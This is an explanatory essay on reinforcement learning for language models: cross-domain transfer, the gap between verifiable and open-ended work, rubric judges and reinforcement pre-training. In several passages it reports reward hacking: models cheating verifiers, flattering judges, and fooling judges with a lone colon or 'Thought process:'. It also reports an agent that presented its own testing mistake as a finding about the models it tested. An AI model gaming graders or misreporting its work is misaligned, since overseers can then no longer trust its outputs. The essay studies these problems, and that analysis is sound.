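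Leading laboratories all use reinforcement learning heavily, and some of their models hardly cheat, so the range is evidence that developers can largely prevent cheating on ordinary tasks, but it doesn't show how. Their training verifiers may have been sound, or they may have trained the cheating away afterwards, in which case some of the earlier training was wasted. Rollouts that succeed by cheating use as much compute as any others and teach the model little about the task.

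### Varied training and reward-seeking

Some researchers expect more varied tasks to encourage reward seeking, in which a model works out what the verifier will reward and does that, instead of learning to do each task well. While the verifier is sound, a model receives the same reward for either strategy. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as reward seeking.

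A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model gets 1,000 updates, and each one raises the odds of whichever strategy succeeded by 1%. In a single environment, a habit suited to that environment and a general habit of seeking reward can both benefit from every update, which multiplies the odds of each by about 21,000. If the updates are instead spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit benefits from only ten and its odds grow by about 10%, while reward-seeking can still benefit from all 1,000. Reward-seeking could then start out a thousand times rarer than each local habit and end up about 19 times as common.

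*Physics of RL*, which presents an earlier toy model, similarly concludes that a large enough variety of tasks can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however unlikely it is at the start. Both results are predictions from simplified mathematics, and real models may have habits that fit neither description. By the same reasoning, variety should also favour useful general habits, such as reading instructions carefully and testing one's own work. Training on fewer kinds of task would weaken the pressure towards reward-seeking, but would also lose the improvement that Zeng and colleagues got from adding environments.

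## How far the gains reach where answers cannot be checked

No program can reliably check most work, such as a business plan or the choice of a research question. If reinforcement learning improves only what a program can check, all other work still depends on human text and judgement, and the data limit still applies. Developers can get around that limit only if practice on mathematics and code also improves other work, or if they find ways to check more kinds of answer.

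The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy expects the largest gains in work that can be checked. He argues that the easier a result is to verify, the easier the task is to automate, because training needs automatic feedback.

### Where progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of AI progress on four measures. Two were the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics tests and the fourth from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets.

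The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. More flexible curves usually fit past results better, so the researchers compared the curves' forecasts instead. They fitted each curve to the early results, measured its errors over the next six months, then added another result and repeated this.

On three measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for how much it sped up.

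On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the results best. Epoch AI suggests one reason is that developers hadn't trained models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, so progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. But a program can also score WeirdML V2, the exception, by measuring the accuracy of the resulting predictions. This suggests that checkable answers aren't enough for faster progress, and that models improve most in settings similar to those they practised in. The study also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers began using more computation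 to produce answers at about the same time.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested directly whether practice in one subject helps in others. They trained six copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each on 3,000 problems from a different subject, and a seventh copy on all 18,000. In the "simulation" problems, the model had to work out what a piece of code would do without running it. The table gives the gains over the base model in percentage points:

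| Subject tested | Trained on that subject | Best result from another single subject | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 16.5 (science) | 19.5 |
| Code | 9.3 | 6.8 (logic) | 9.7 |
| Science | 3.7 | 7.7 (simulation) | 8.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 25.4 | 4.4 (simulation) | 23.7 |
| Simulation | 8.0 | 2.5 (tables) | 7.5 |
| Questions about tables | 23.2 | 8.7 (simulation) | 21.7 |

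Qwen improved noticeably at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects. Science questions improved its mathematics almost as much as mathematics problems did, but they improved its science less than most other subjects did. To improve at logic, simulation or tables, it needed training in that subject. Cheng and colleagues think the difference arose because Qwen's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost any subject could bring out abilities it already had. In the other subjects, it probably had to learn new skills. A model with 32 billion parameters showed a very similar pattern.

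Some of the mathematics gains may be peculiar to Qwen models, which, as described earlier, can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. The researchers also chose the version of each model that did best on average across the tests, which makes all the gains look slightly larger.

Public research on reinforcement learning has concentrated on mathematics and code. In one experiment, training on mathematics alone added only 1.5 to 5.2 points in the other five subjects. All six subjects have definite answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training makes a model better at editing or negotiating. But if mathematics problems barely help with logic puzzles, we have little reason to assume they help much with essays.

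Training on a wide range of subjects worked better than training on one. The copy trained on all six came within two points of each subject's specialised copy and beat three of them, though it had six times as many problems. Frontier laboratories train on far more kinds of task, so their models may transfer more to unfamiliar work. Cheng and colleagues found that filtering problems by difficulty improved results in the subject a model practised but reduced the benefit to other subjects.

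### Code that passes its tests

Even in programming, an automatic check covers only part of what makes work acceptable. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and grades its solution by running software tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-generated changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

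Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would get 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

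The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes didn't fix the problem or broke something else. A training run that used the same tests to verify answers would have rewarded all of these changes.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, which would mean the gap is widening. But when METR counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, so the study provides little evidence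 about the trend.

### Epoch AI's staff tasks

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work. For each task, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, it lists the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

The October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A verifier that checked only whether the experiment ran would have missed the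 mistake.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which shows that benchmarks can miss large differences between models. Two Claude models did meet the standard Epoch AI expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

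The choice of tasks affects the finding that no model met the standard. Epoch AI had already dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the organisation now partly automates that work. If testers drop tasks once models master them, the tasks that remain will always be ones that models fail.

### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think forecasts that AI will automate AI research rely too much on tests with easily checked answers.

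Their main evidence is an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and chips for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

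The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers. But they dismissed those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both agents spent less than half of their money. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in nearly all the same ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but scores this low are hard to explain by bias alone.

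This is good evidence that a gap existed in the summer of 2026, but not that it is growing, which would require comparing progress on both kinds of task over time. Naam attempts this comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data on its own research work. In that data, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from METR's benchmark had implied. That is evidence against the projections, but progress on real work may still have been fast.

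The best evidence against the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, graphic design, video and data analysis. Few of these projects have a single right answer. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the highest success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026.

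Other results support the same conclusion. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, though code is usually considered easy to check. A year earlier, OpenAI had asked professionals in 44 occupations to compare work by models and people without knowing which was which. Its models' win rate had risen from about 10% to 35% in a year, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

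Kapoor and Narayanan's own project has also had a success. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed human help once, when it could not find some credentials it had stored.

Whether these figures show a growing gap depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose a mathematics test score rose from 50% to 80% while the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1%. The gap would widen from 47.5 to 63.9 percentage points. But the odds of success in mathematics would rise fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1, while the odds in freelance work would rise about 7.5-fold, so by that measure models would be improving faster at freelance work. The gap in percentage points will also shrink once mathematics scores approach 100%, as FrontierMath scores nearly have, even if open-ended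 work improves slowly.

I would therefore separate two claims. A gap certainly exists, but the evidence that it is growing is weak.

### Marking answers against written criteria

Developers can widen what reinforcement learning covers by replacing the verifier with a language model that marks answers against written criteria, known as a rubric. Suppose the prompt asks whether someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin can also take ibuprofen. A doctor, or another model, writes a list of what a good answer should contain and gives each item a weight. Warning about bleeding might get 5, advising the person to ask a doctor or pharmacist 3, and explaining the reason 2. For each rollout, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

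r = Σ w·c / Σ w

where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer that gives the warning and the reason but not the advice scores 7/10, or 0.7.

Training then continues as before. If four rollouts score 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation 0.29, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.37, +0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. A verifier that passed only answers meeting every criterion would have given the last three the same mark. Partial marks therefore let the model learn even when no answer is fully right.

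Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A strong model used a reference answer to write criteria for each question, and a judge model used those criteria to score a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers during training. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the resulting model scored roughly 30% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a single overall mark from the judge. Moonshot used a related method for Kimi K2, which compared pairs of its own answers against written criteria. Moonshot kept training it as a judge on tasks with verifiable answers, hoping that its judgement would carry over to other tasks.

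The method works only as well as the judge. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found that a model in training began to open its answers by praising the question and to praise its own answers. They had to add criteria to penalise this. A model can fool a judge even when the judge has a reference answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues showed that judges often accepted a response consisting only of a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". These are forms of reward hacking, and a model has more ways to do it with a judge that reads prose than with an answer key.

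Cheng and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem. Their science questions had open-ended answers, so they used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge whether each response meant the same as the reference answer. They considered these judgments noisy and filtered the questions more strictly, keeping only those that a strong model solved much more often than a weak one. This removed 89% of the science questions that had survived earlier filtering, compared with 54% in mathematics and 24% in code.

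Stronger judges have weaknesses too. In Epoch AI's November tests, models preferred their own work to better work by people, and a judge with that bias would reinforce the model's existing habits. TheZvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but one would expect that result from training that relies heavily on AI graders.

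Some evidence about AI judges is also encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. So an AI judge can recognise poor research that an AI agent can't yet improve. In reinforcement learning, the judge may be good enough before the model is, but the model will still learn little if all its attempts are about equally bad.

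Criteria can also include strict conditions. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. Their order is reversed on Epoch AI's staff tasks. Differences between the tasks could explain the reversal, but it shows that a high score against one list of criteria is a poor guide to performance against another.

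In the summer of 2025, rumours circulated that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would extend reinforcement learning to every subject. The company had released no such system by April 2026, according to The Decoder.

### Turning ordinary text into tasks

Another approach needs no criteria, because it takes the answers from existing text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong, Dong and colleagues cut a text off partway through and had a model reason before predicting the next token. The model got a reward of 1 if its prediction matched the text and 0 if it didn't.

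A model might have to continue the text "The train left at 3:15 and the journey took 50 minutes, so it arrived at". It is more likely to predict 4:05 if it works through the sum than if it answers at once. Ordinary pretraining directly raises the probability of the correct token. Reinforcement pre-training instead raises the probability of the reasoning that led to it, and that reasoning may be useful elsewhere. Any page of text can supply such tasks, so nobody has to write questions or an answer key.

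Most tokens aren't worth training on, because they are either obvious or impossible to work out. The researchers used a small model to find tokens that were hard to predict, and trained only on those. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, and trained it on solutions to competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy at predicting the hardest tokens rose from about 20% to 24%. Ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards also improved this model more than it improved the original.

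The choice of text limits what this result shows, because mathematical solutions contain many steps that a reader can work out and a novel contains few. The method also marks a sensible prediction as wrong if the author chose another word.

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the second problem by having the model predict a whole sentence or step. A judge model decided whether the prediction meant the same as the original. In some tasks the model saw only the text before the gap, and in others it also saw the text after. Requiring an exact match in meaning proved too strict, because the model might cover in one sentence what the author had spread over several, so the researchers let the judge compare the prediction with a longer stretch of the original. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 3.0 points on MMLU, 8.1 on GPQA Diamond and 6.6 on AIME 2024. However,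 using a judge brings back the weaknesses of marking by criteria. All three tests also have checkable answers, so the gains don't show that the model became better at open-ended work.

Both methods use a great deal of computation. If a model makes eight attempts at each prediction and writes 1,000 tokens each time, it generates 8,000 tokens to learn from one token of human text. Each generated token takes about a third more computation than a token in ordinary pretraining, so each predicted token takes about 10,700 times as much. With the compute that Microsoft AI used for 33.55 trillion tokens, a developer could train on only about 3 billion this way. Predicting whole sentences reduces the computation per token of text, but not nearly enough to apply the method to all of the training text.

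As with ensembles, the extra computing could be worthwhile once a laboratory has more chips than it can use on fresh text. But the model is still rewarded for matching what a person wrote, so it gets no reward for continuing an essay with a better argument than the author's. These methods may therefore help a model learn more from existing text, but they can't by themselves make it better than the people who wrote that text.
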